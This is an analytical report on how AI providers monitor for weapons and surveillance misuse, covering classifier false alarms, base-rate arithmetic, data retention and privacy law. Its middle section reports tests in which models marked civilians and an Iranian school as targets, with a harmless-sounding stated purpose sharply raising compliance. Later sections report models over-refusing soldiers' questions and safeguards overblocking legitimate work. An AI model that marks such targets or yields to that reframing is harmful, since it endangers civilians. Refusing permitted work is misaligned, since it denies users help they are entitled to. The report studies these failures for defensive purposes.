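False alarms appeared once the classifier began monitoring a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. Hierarchical summarisation corrected these mistakes because, when a model reviewed the conversations together, they were plainly about current events. Anthropic judges that the classifier works well on real traffic but gives no count of the false flags. The prompts it describes catching were deliberately alarming ones written by its own testers, who didn't know about the classifier.

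Conventional weapons are harder to screen for. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) announces new classifiers that detect and block requests related to weapons development. The company added them after finding the kind of misuse seen in the Yemeni and Russian cases. It concedes that they "will be imperfect" because of dual-use engineering, but considers it better to start with something and improve it than to leave the risk alone. Anthropic did not announce the classifiers' recall, false-positive rate or running cost.

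The company's own tests show why a clean separation is unlikely. Models wrote software that made a simulated drone release a weight over a target, cope with wind and navigate when satellite navigation failed. Claude Opus 5's software landed almost every drop on a fixed mark. A company that delivers medicine to remote villages would need much of the same software, and might well call the landing spot a "target".

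Surveillance also overlaps with ordinary work. In another test, models had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on a case with 37,000 words of posts. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read them. A platform's fraud team also links accounts in this way. Anthropic says the new classifiers block weapons development, but does not explain how they would treat this kind of work.

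### Asking models to find targets

Two months later an outside test found no sign of such classifiers when models helped to select targets. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a firm that evaluates AI models, ran three exercises for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). In one, models marked targets in drone pictures of a fictional Ukrainian battlefield that contained soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. In another, models reported whether they could see people in a drone's pictures. Whenever a model reported people, a simulated strike followed and the model saw the result.

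In the third exercise, the researchers asked models to mark and rank targets in real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. The images were taken before an American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

No classifier blocked any request, and the models seldom refused. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 selected at least one target in 71% of cases. Other models did so less often, but giving the task a harmless-sounding purpose raised the rate from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6% to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

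The stated purpose made less difference in Minab, at least for Claude. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports on a study of 14 models by eight developers, with 32 trials under each condition. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials with the plain request and 72% with the changed purpose, a difference of one trial. Three OpenAI models never marked it with the plain request, but did so in 28% to 41% of trials with the changed purpose.

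Most models also continued after seeing casualties. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that one picture looked like "a scene with casualties", then reported a person below and chose the drone's next stop. Because the model had described the picture correctly, a separate monitor that read this reasoning could have raised a flag without being any better than the model at understanding images.

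The study does not rule out that the providers noticed something, because the researchers could not have seen a classifier silently mark an account for later review. The gap may also reflect how Anthropic defined its new classifiers, since marking a person in a photograph is closer to using a weapon than to developing one. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples broke its rules and that it was working on further safeguards. OpenAI said it was preparing model changes that would cover drones.

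Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon or ask them to decide on strikes, which they usually refuse to do. General-purpose models are also too slow and too large to guide most drones directly. The researchers see a more practical danger, which is that the models could be used to label large amounts of battlefield footage for training a smaller targeting system.

These results are consistent with the views of Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. In remarks published by the institute, she calls existing guardrails for surveillance and high-stakes decisions "deeply lacking". She argues that users can defeat them by accident as well as on purpose, so companies that cannot protect their systems in ordinary use are very unlikely to do so in complex military operations.

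The Vals study supports her argument, but the results for chemical and biological weapons count against its broadest version. Anthropic made its safeguards against those weapons hard to break while adding few extra refusals, in a field where the blocked knowledge is specialised and rarely needed. Her argument is much stronger for drones and databases, where strict blocking would obstruct many honest engineers.

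Khlaaf also argues that the debate over companies' "red lines" distracts from a more basic problem: generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting and is often right only about half the time. None of the safeguards described above would solve this, because they check whether a customer is breaking the rules. An army with an approved exception could pass every check and still receive a target list that mistakenly includes a school.

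### Activity and content compared

Activity-level triggers and content-based monitoring fail in different places:

| | Activity-level triggers | Content-based monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Load, volume, timing, tool calls, links between accounts | Requests, answers, pictures, stated purpose |
| What it misses | Purpose, and small jobs that leave no pattern | False claims about purpose, work split into innocent pieces, use of the answer elsewhere |
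| False alarms | Likely to be common where civilian work has the same steps; no measured rates for military or surveillance use | 0.05% of harmless queries in Anthropic's best system; about 7% to 20% of harmless look-alikes in Google's tests |
| Privacy cost | Low for chip readings, higher for bills, high for detailed tool logs | High, because software reads everything and staff may read some of it |
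| Speed | Seconds for chips, but often days or months for patterns in an account | Before or during the answer; later for summaries and investigators |
| Cost | Low where the company already keeps the records, plus the cost of review | About 1% extra computing in Anthropic's best system, plus the cost of review |
| Must the provider host the model? | No for chips, bills and traffic; usually yes for tool calls | Yes, unless the customer hands over the text |

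Content indicates purpose better than activity patterns do, as the Chinese status reports and the Russian drone labels show. Reading it also lets a provider act on a single request, before there is a pattern for an activity-level trigger to detect.

The Vals tests illustrate the original argument for monitoring activity as well as text. Several models became far more willing to help when the stated purpose changed, but the new wording would not have affected a trigger that counted pictures. Such a trigger also could not have distinguished pictures of a battlefield from pictures of a vineyard, so its resistance to lies is useful only if something else has already made the activity suspicious.

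The case for activity-level triggers is strongest where nobody can read the content. A cloud company may have promised not to open its customers' files, as Microsoft did, or the customer may run an open-weight model on rented machines. Such models are capable enough to be useful for surveillance. When Anthropic asked models to work out where photographs had been taken, the open-weight Kimi K3 had a median error of 385 kilometres, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 5's 384, and it placed more photographs within one kilometre. If a secret police force ran Kimi K3 in a rented data centre, the model's developer would never see the prompts, but there would be a record of payments, storage and computing load.

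When both kinds of signal are available, a provider has to decide how to combine them. Suppose an activity-level trigger catches 80% of forbidden accounts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, while a content classifier catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results are:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both react | 80% × 90% = 72% | 2% × 5% = 0.1% |
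| Flag if either reacts | 100% − (20% × 10%) = 98% | 100% − (98% × 95%) = 6.9% |

A provider could sensibly use the looser rule to choose accounts for another automatic check, and require the stricter rule to be met before suspending anybody. But the monitors' mistakes are probably related, so the true false-positive rate under the stricter rule would be higher than 0.1%. For example, a defence magazine that sorts a large archive of war photographs would set off both monitors for the same innocent reason.

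The order of the checks also affects privacy. Suppose an account has a model label 300,000 aerial photographs in a week. The volume alone doesn't prove misuse, but it could justify running a content classifier on a random sample of 200. If the sample shows vines, the provider can close the case without examining the other 299,800. If it shows trenches and soldiers, an investigator still has to find out whether the customer is building a weapon, running a news archive or clearing mines.

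## How many alarms would be false

Most flagged accounts would probably belong to honest customers, because forbidden use is rare. People tend to overlook this when they judge a detector by how many offenders it catches, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

### The arithmetic of rare violators

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly forbidden, follows from recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate:

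precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are violators and set off the trigger. The denominator adds the share that are honest but still set it off.

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 100 of them violators, and its trigger has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The trigger catches 95 violators. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, or 9,999. Of the 10,094 flagged accounts, 95 are violators, a precision of a little under 1%, so reviewers would open about 106 accounts for every violator they found.

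Better recall would barely improve precision, which would still be only 1% if the trigger caught all 100 violators. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to almost 9%, so a provider with limited time should usually work on reducing false alarms first.

The number of violators is the least certain of these assumptions. Anthropic publishes only a selection of misuse cases, so counting them does not give a base rate, and researchers have to assume one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict unethical behaviour before it happens, assumes 8%, taken from the share of user requests that are malicious. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most a quarter of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. At that base rate, a monitor that only just met both conditions would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If there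 were 100 violators in a million accounts, only about one in 370 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to check the flagged accounts again. Suppose a second trigger has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first. Of the 95 violators it keeps 85.5 on average, and of the 9,999 honest accounts it keeps about 100. Precision rises to about 46%, while overall recall falls to 95% × 90% = 85.5%. The gain depends on how common violators are:

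| Violators per million accounts (assumed) | Precision with one check | Precision with two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 99% |

But two checks for dual-use work are rarely independent, because whatever made a drone-mapping firm look suspicious to the first check is likely to make it look suspicious to the second. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged about 14% of harmless security questions. If the second check in the example wrongly kept 14% of the honest accounts instead of 1%, about 1,400 of them would remain, and precision would be under 6%.

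Researchers at EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the military, ran into a shared error of this kind. To measure how often models refuse soldiers' questions for *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, they at first used another language model to judge the replies. The judge marked many complete answers as refusals, typically because the violent subject matter triggered its own safety training. The researchers solved the problem by searching the replies for phrases such as "I can't" and giving the judge only those that contained one.

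A second check is more useful if it draws on different information. Confirming that a customer is a crop-spraying company, for instance, does not depend on how its code looks. Two readers of the same text can also complement each other. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess the safety of a conversation immediately after each of its own replies. Since June 2026 this method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, so its blind spots clearly differ from theirs to some extent. However, because the same model writes the replies and makes the assessment, a user who has deceived Claude about the purpose of a project might deceive the assessment as well.

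### Test results that look better than they are

A detector's measured precision depends on the mix of cases in the test. Rahman and Tajdari's detector of AI training reached a precision of 97.4% in a test where 62% of the runs were training. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would fall to about 25% if only one job in a hundred were training, and to about 3% if one in a thousand were.

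The share of alarms that are false also depends on the kinds of innocent cases in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines software meant to detect AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had an 88% chance of scoring a randomly chosen attacked agent above an innocent one. But with its threshold set to catch about 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, it raised about 12 false alarms for each correct one, a precision of 7.6%. In that test, 27% of the innocent cases resembled attacks. Precision would have been 11.7% with only ordinary innocent cases and 3.9% with only look-alikes. When attacks made up one in a thousand cases, precision on the mixed set fell to 0.4%.

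When 2% of cases were attacks, 23.8% of the alarms from a more capable detector in the same study were correct, and it caught only 68% of the attacks. The study tested for agents under attack rather than agents doing surveillance, so the figures do not carry over directly. They still give some idea of how a laboratory detector performs when it has to find rare cases among similar innocent ones.

Models with the same summary score can have very different false-alarm rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests whether language models can detect insider threats at a fictional company. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.80 for their final verdicts. But DeepSeek had a false-positive rate of 2.1% on baseline activity and referred three people for further investigation, while Llama had a rate of 81.3% and referred 41.

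It also matters what the rate counts. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The comparison is with another classifier, so misuse that both of them miss does not lower these figures. And the unit is a conversation, not a customer. If an honest customer has 100 conversations and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is:

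1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The flags would cluster on customers whose work looks suspicious, so fewer customers would receive a flag, but some would receive many. The telemetry study has the same complication, because Rahman and Tajdari scored windows of about 30 seconds. At a rate of 3.06% and 120 windows an hour, an honest job would set off three or four false alarms an hour on average. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove random errors, but not the errors on a job that resembles training the whole time.

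### What zero false alarms can prove

A simple rule gives the highest false-positive rate that remains plausible after a test with no false alarms. If the true rate is f, the chance that n innocent cases all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives approximately:

f ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. After 100 innocent cases without a false alarm, a false-positive rate of up to about 3% therefore remains plausible, and 3% of the honest accounts in the example would be about 30,000 people. To show that at least half the alarms would be correct, the provider would need to show that the rate is below about 0.01%, which would take roughly 32,000 innocent cases in a row without a false alarm.

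*SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial filter for harmful text, calculates precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false-positive rate. This is sensible because the observed rates would give a precision of 100% whenever a test produced no false alarms, even if it contained few cases.

The rule also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the trigger's inputs in actual use. Testing Anthropic's nuclear classifier on more invented prompts would have lowered 3/n, but those prompts might still not have included the news discussions that later set it off.

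### Error rates in working systems

Banks have used triggers on payments for decades. Software checks each customer's transactions against a set of rules or a risk score, analysts review the alerts, and the bank reports to the authorities whatever still looks suspicious. A widely repeated industry estimate is that more than nine in ten alerts are false. The estimate is rough, partly because banks often never learn whether a customer they reported had committed a crime.

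Bankers often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are wrong. This makes comparisons confusing, because the term normally means the share of honest customers who receive an alert. In the example with a million accounts, 99% of alerts are wrong, while the false-positive rate in the normal sense is 1%. Banks also have verified identities and often years of payment history, so an AI provider looking for something as loosely defined as surveillance should probably expect to do worse than they do.

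The closest equivalents at AI companies are the safeguards against hacking and biological weapons. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a new classifier for cyberattacks and acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older, less capable model.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) uses Anthropic's own results for the next version to show how much false alarms can reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests computer work through typed commands, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

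OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for Codex, its coding agent. The company's *Cyber Safety* page says that automated monitors send suspicious traffic to a weaker model and may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no rate.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most, while professional work in virology and drug development stayed blocked.

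*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If that is right, and the two versions received similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. These figures cannot go straight into the formula, because a false-positive rate also requires the number of harmless requests that passed.

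Some of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers with a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When a harmless request falls inside the margin, the block counts as a false positive, but it results from Anthropic's choice of threshold as well as the classifier's errors.

### Refusing soldiers' questions

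EdgeRunner's study is the most direct measurement of mistakes on military subjects, although it measures refusals by the models themselves rather than by a separate trigger. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask, and the researchers put them to 31 public models. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Some models also gave vague answers that avoided the question, in up to 21.3% of cases.

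Refusal rates varied widely between companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% and returned a blank for another 12.8%, which the researchers attribute to a separate filter. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% when it answered immediately and 83.3% when it reasoned first.

The veterans picked questions that a model was likely to consider unsafe, so these rates don't reflect a soldier's normal work. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models serve the military badly. Whether a request is legitimate also depends on who is asking. A model that cannot verify that the user is a soldier might reasonably decline a question about terrorist tactics. Someone can identify that refusal as a mistake only if they know who the user is, which is one reason to put more weight on verified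 accounts than on better classifiers.

### Who bears the mistakes

False alarms fall mostly on honest customers whose work resembles the forbidden use. With surveillance and weapons, these customers are often people who investigate such uses. A human rights researcher documenting an airstrike may collect hundreds of videos, work out where each was filmed, identify the unit involved and compile a file on its commander. The researcher, like an investigative reporter, would score highly on a trigger based on bulk collection, identity matching and files on individuals.

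Anthropic's cyber rules already affect work of this kind. Their "low-risk dual use" category includes identifying people from open sources and research on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Anthropic does not consider this category highly concerning and expects to allow many of the requests, but it still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. A reporter investigating a hacking group could therefore lose access to the best model for such research.

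Language is another source of unequal error. A classifier whose harmless training examples are mostly in English has had less chance to learn what innocent conversation looks like in other languages. *SITO* covers English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Error rates need to be measured separately for each language because an overall average can hide a serious problem. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's million honest customers write in a language with a 10% false-positive rate, while everyone else faces a rate of 1%. The overall rate is only 1.09%, even though those 10,000 customers are ten times as likely as the others to be wrongly flagged.

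A surveillance trigger might also be biased by the cases it was trained on. Many of the operations that providers have exposed worked in Chinese, Persian or Russian. A classifier trained on them could treat those languages, or the names of particular cities and ministries, as warning signs. Exiled journalists and dissidents use the same languages and write about the same ministries, so the trigger could flag the people under surveillance. No one has measured this bias in these systems, but it is a risk to test for.

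Large companies can often resolve a false alarm more easily than individuals can. OpenAI lets users regain full access to Codex by verifying their identity, and businesses can request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. A freelance reporter has no such representative, and a reporter who uses a pseudonym for safety may not want to verify their identity.

### Why a flag can be wrong more often than a halt

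Whether a precision of 1% is acceptable depends on what happens after the alarm. Let p be the precision, H the harm prevented by stopping one violator, and C the harm done by stopping one honest customer. An automatic halt does more good than harm only if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

In the example with one check, stopping a violator would have to prevent at least 105 times as much harm as a mistaken halt causes. With two independent checks, the ratio falls to about 1.2. H and C are hard to estimate, but the inequality shows why the same error rate can be tolerable in biology and intolerable elsewhere. Anthropic accepted many false positives in biology because it thought that a single misuse could be catastrophic (a potentially enormous H), and because a blocked user still received an answer from a weaker model (a moderate C). C is much higher when a halt closes the account of a small firm that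 depends on an AI agent for its daily work.

When the alarm only sends the account to a reviewer, C is mainly the reviewer's time and the intrusion on the customer. If each of the 10,094 reviews took 15 minutes, the provider would need about 2,500 hours of work, or between three and four working days for each violator found. A large company could afford this. It could also start with the worst cases. Claude's self-assessment, for example, gives each conversation a priority score for human review. But after a long run of innocent accounts, reviewers may become careless and clear some of the 95 violators too.

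Many responses fall between a flag and a halt. OpenAI wrote that it planned to move Codex from checks on whole accounts to checks on single requests in most cases, which would make each mistake less disruptive because the customer's other work could continue. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a harsher rule for customers who connect their own software to its most capable models: once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the company may temporarily limit their access while it reviews the case. The limit applies before anyone has confirmed the suspicion, so the harm from a false alarm depends on how long the review takes and what the customer was doing. A mountain rescue service looking for a missing walker could not wait until the next morning, though a firm that maps farmland probably could.

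## What monitoring reveals about ordinary users

A review exposes what a customer was doing even if it clears them. Since most flags are likely to be wrong, investigators would mostly open the records of people who had broken no rule, and software would already have examined everyone else's. A provider that wants to stop secret police from spying on citizens has to monitor its own users, including some of those citizens.

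A provider's monitoring can also involve the same bulk collection, identity matching, scoring and reporting to authorities as a surveillance operation. The provider is looking for misuse rather than dissent, and its users have agreed to the monitoring, at least by accepting the terms of service. These differences matter, but they last only as long as the provider keeps to its purpose, which a new owner or a court order could change.

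### What each signal exposes

Coarse chip readings reveal the least about users. A cloud company that records power draw once a second can tell roughly what kind of job is running and when, but almost nothing about the people involved.

Bills and sign-in records are much more personal. Suppose a newspaper's account shows 40 hours of Persian transcription in one week and several sign-ins from a hotel in Istanbul. Anyone with those records could guess, without reading the transcripts, that a reporter had been interviewing Iranian exiles, and could start looking for them near the hotel. The provider's finance staff might see the records, as might a company that resells the service. The Whisper Leak experiments showed that outsiders can also learn something from encrypted traffic. The log of an agent's tool calls reveals nearly as much as the content itself.

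The claim that activity data is private because it contains no text therefore holds only for the crudest signals. Governments evidently find the more detailed signals useful. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for non-content data between January and June 2026, compared with 146 for content. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 224 non-content requests and disclosed data in 146 of them, covering 307 accounts. The law probably explains part of the gap between non-content and content requests. In the United States, investigators can generally get basic account records with a subpoena, but for messages they need a warrant, which is harder to obtain.

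Contracts also protect account details, usage statistics and billing information less than they protect content. For example, OpenAI lets business customers choose the region where it stores their content, but not where it stores this other data.

### Why linking is so useful and so intrusive

Monitors with access to earlier sessions catch many more projects split across sessions than monitors that check each session alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation might come from a student, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

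To make that connection, the provider must still have the first conversation when the second one arrives. It must also know that the same person wrote both, which can mean matching accounts, and it needs a running record of what each customer has done.

The same record can expose private matters that no single message would. Suppose that over two weeks a woman asks a chatbot how to open a bank account in her own name, then about flats in another city, then about child custody. Anyone who read all three questions would probably conclude that she was planning to leave her husband. Matching accounts can also expose people who use a pseudonym. A reporter who keeps one account for sensitive stories and another for recipes loses the pseudonym's protection once the provider notices that both use the same phone.

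A provider could limit the intrusion by linking only sessions that already look suspicious. But it would then miss operators who make every session look innocent, and they are the main reason for linking sessions.

### How long providers keep conversations

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its service for software developers for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved business customers can opt for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts and answers after processing a request. Free and paid consumer plans do not offer this option.

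OpenAI's tools for transcribing and translating audio files keep no abuse-monitoring logs. A customer who used them to transcribe a million intercepted calls would leave usage and billing records but no audio or transcripts for a reviewer to check, so an activity-level trigger might be the only kind available.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models and began storing prompts and answers for 30 days, including those from business customers who had previously opted out. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company did so because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. According to Axios, the company expected the decision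 to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

On 19 August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations without giving OpenAI staff access to them. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes Anthropic's change of policy to business customers who found the stronger models difficult to use with sensitive information.

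However, the 30-day rule remains the default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, it applies to every Fable and Mythos model, including those released in November. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work until the new system is available to them. Real-time classifiers still check all their traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement.

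OpenAI's promise of zero retention is also conditional. OpenAI can withdraw it for a particular customer's use of a model if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI gives the customer written notice first, which is fair to honest businesses but also means that a dishonest customer is warned.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are | Who can read a flagged conversation |
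|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's developer service, default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer |
| Anthropic's most capable models, default | Anthropic's or its cloud partner's storage, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's own staff |

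### Reducing what people can see

The most common protection is to let people read only what software has flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff assess a flagged ChatGPT conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They then dismiss the flag, act on a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a stored conversation, and the reviewer cannot alter the log. Limiting review to flagged material means that staff see into only a small share of honest accounts, but also that nobody looks at misuse that scores just below the threshold.

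Deleting data quickly limits the damage from a leak or a curious employee, but it hides slow patterns. If a provider keeps data for only 30 days, it can see just four or five reports at a time from a police office that writes one stability report a week. The provider could instead delete the text and keep a few yes-or-no marks, such as whether the customer has ever built a watch list. This stores far less, but it creates a lasting record of suspicions about the customer, who may never see it.

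Deletion also has exceptions. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer than 30 days, and if most flags are wrong, most of the conversations it keeps longest will belong to honest people. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

### Leaving the records with the customer

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its prompts and answers on its own systems, or on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated software examines related conversations together. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the risk's category and severity and decides whether to act, while the customer receives the full alert. A customer who disagrees can share the text and appeal.

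Under this design, OpenAI's employees cannot see the conversations, but its software has to decrypt them to check them. The design also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a reviewer who sees only "surveillance, high severity" cannot tell a secret police force from a bank's fraud team unless the customer volunteers the evidence.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that goes further in one respect. It sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do without Anthropic's employees needing to review anything. This makes sense when a thief has stolen a company's password or an employee misuses its account. It would not help if the company were a front for an intelligence agency, because the agency would be reviewing its own flags. Anthropic names cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials as threats,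 but not surveillance. For a trigger aimed at surveillance to work, the provider would need to receive at least a limited signal, as OpenAI does.

Sealed hardware could make such promises easier to verify. Some processors can encrypt part of their memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Before sending any data, the customer requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it has loaded. If this matches a program that the customer or an independent auditor has inspected, the customer releases the decryption key. The program then scans the conversations in protected memory and sends out only what its code allows, such as a category and a severity.

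The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed processors by tampering with the hardware. The provider also has to decide whether to publish the classifier inside, since publishing it lets anyone check what it looks for, including people who want to evade it.

### Studying groups instead of individuals

Providers can also study how people use a model without looking at individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, was an early tool for doing this. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio then removes groups that are too small and has a model check the remaining descriptions for private details.

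These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) cites an attack called CLIOPATRA, in which an attacker adds specially written conversations to the data so that Clio's summaries reveal information from a targeted user's conversation. *CanaryBench* (2026) presents a stress test for such leaks in summaries of grouped conversations.

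Clio's successors use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. In its simplest form, the rule for any possible result is:

probability with a given conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so a reader can learn very little about whether that conversation was in the data. A common method adds random noise to each count, typically about 1/ε, or 10 in this example. This would hardly change a count of 5,000 conversations, but it would hide a count of 3.

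*Urania* (2025) applies this idea to chatbot conversations. It groups them with a differentially private method, uses noisy counts to drop small groups, and publishes noisy keyword counts for each remaining group. A model then writes the summaries from the published keywords alone, without access to the conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator, without anyone viewing the individual images or conversations.

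Urania protects each conversation separately, but most people have many. The limits multiply across a user's conversations, so with ε at 0.1, the overall limit for a user with 50 conversations is e^(50 × 0.1), or about 148, which is too loose to give much protection. Extending the guarantee to whole users remains an open problem for Urania.

A method designed to hide individuals cannot identify an offender. The noise conceals rare cases, such as a surveillance operation run from one account. Aggregate analysis is better suited to estimating how common a forbidden use is. For example, a noisy count of about 100 suspicious accounts in a million would give a provider a rough base rate for calculating false alarms, without naming anyone. The provider would still need a tool that links activity to accounts to stop any of the 100.

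### European law and professional secrecy

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and gives location data and online identifiers as examples. A sign-in record linked to a user is therefore personal data even though it contains no messages.

The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, to use no more of it than their purpose requires and to keep it no longer than necessary. A provider would probably rely on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse, which it must weigh against the interests of its users. A 30-day log is easier to justify on this basis than a permanent profile of every customer. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about political opinions, religion and health, and a monitor designed to detect the persecution of dissidents or religious minorities would process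 a lot of it.

The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Automatically closing the account of a freelancer who depends on it might well count as one. European law therefore gives providers another reason to have a person review a flag before they halt any activity.

Business customers have duties to their own clients. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters to patients normally decides how the data may be used, and the model's provider follows the hospital's instructions. If the provider also analyses the letters for its own safety purposes, it may take on separate legal responsibilities. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports and non-public information. Adding a supplier that stores such data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts.

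However, secrecy rules do not always forbid storage. OpenAI lets healthcare customers that have signed a special agreement process patients' information under some arrangements where OpenAI keeps the data. The concern for many organisations is that a stranger will read their data, so a provider may be able to keep the records it needs for linking if it restricts human access tightly enough.

### When should a flag reach the police?

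On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. Monitoring had flagged the account and staff had discussed it, but they concluded that the activity did not meet the company's standard for a report, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

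British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the killings. He wanted a single national threshold for when AI companies must report users, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported. The province later sued OpenAI for failing to alert the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

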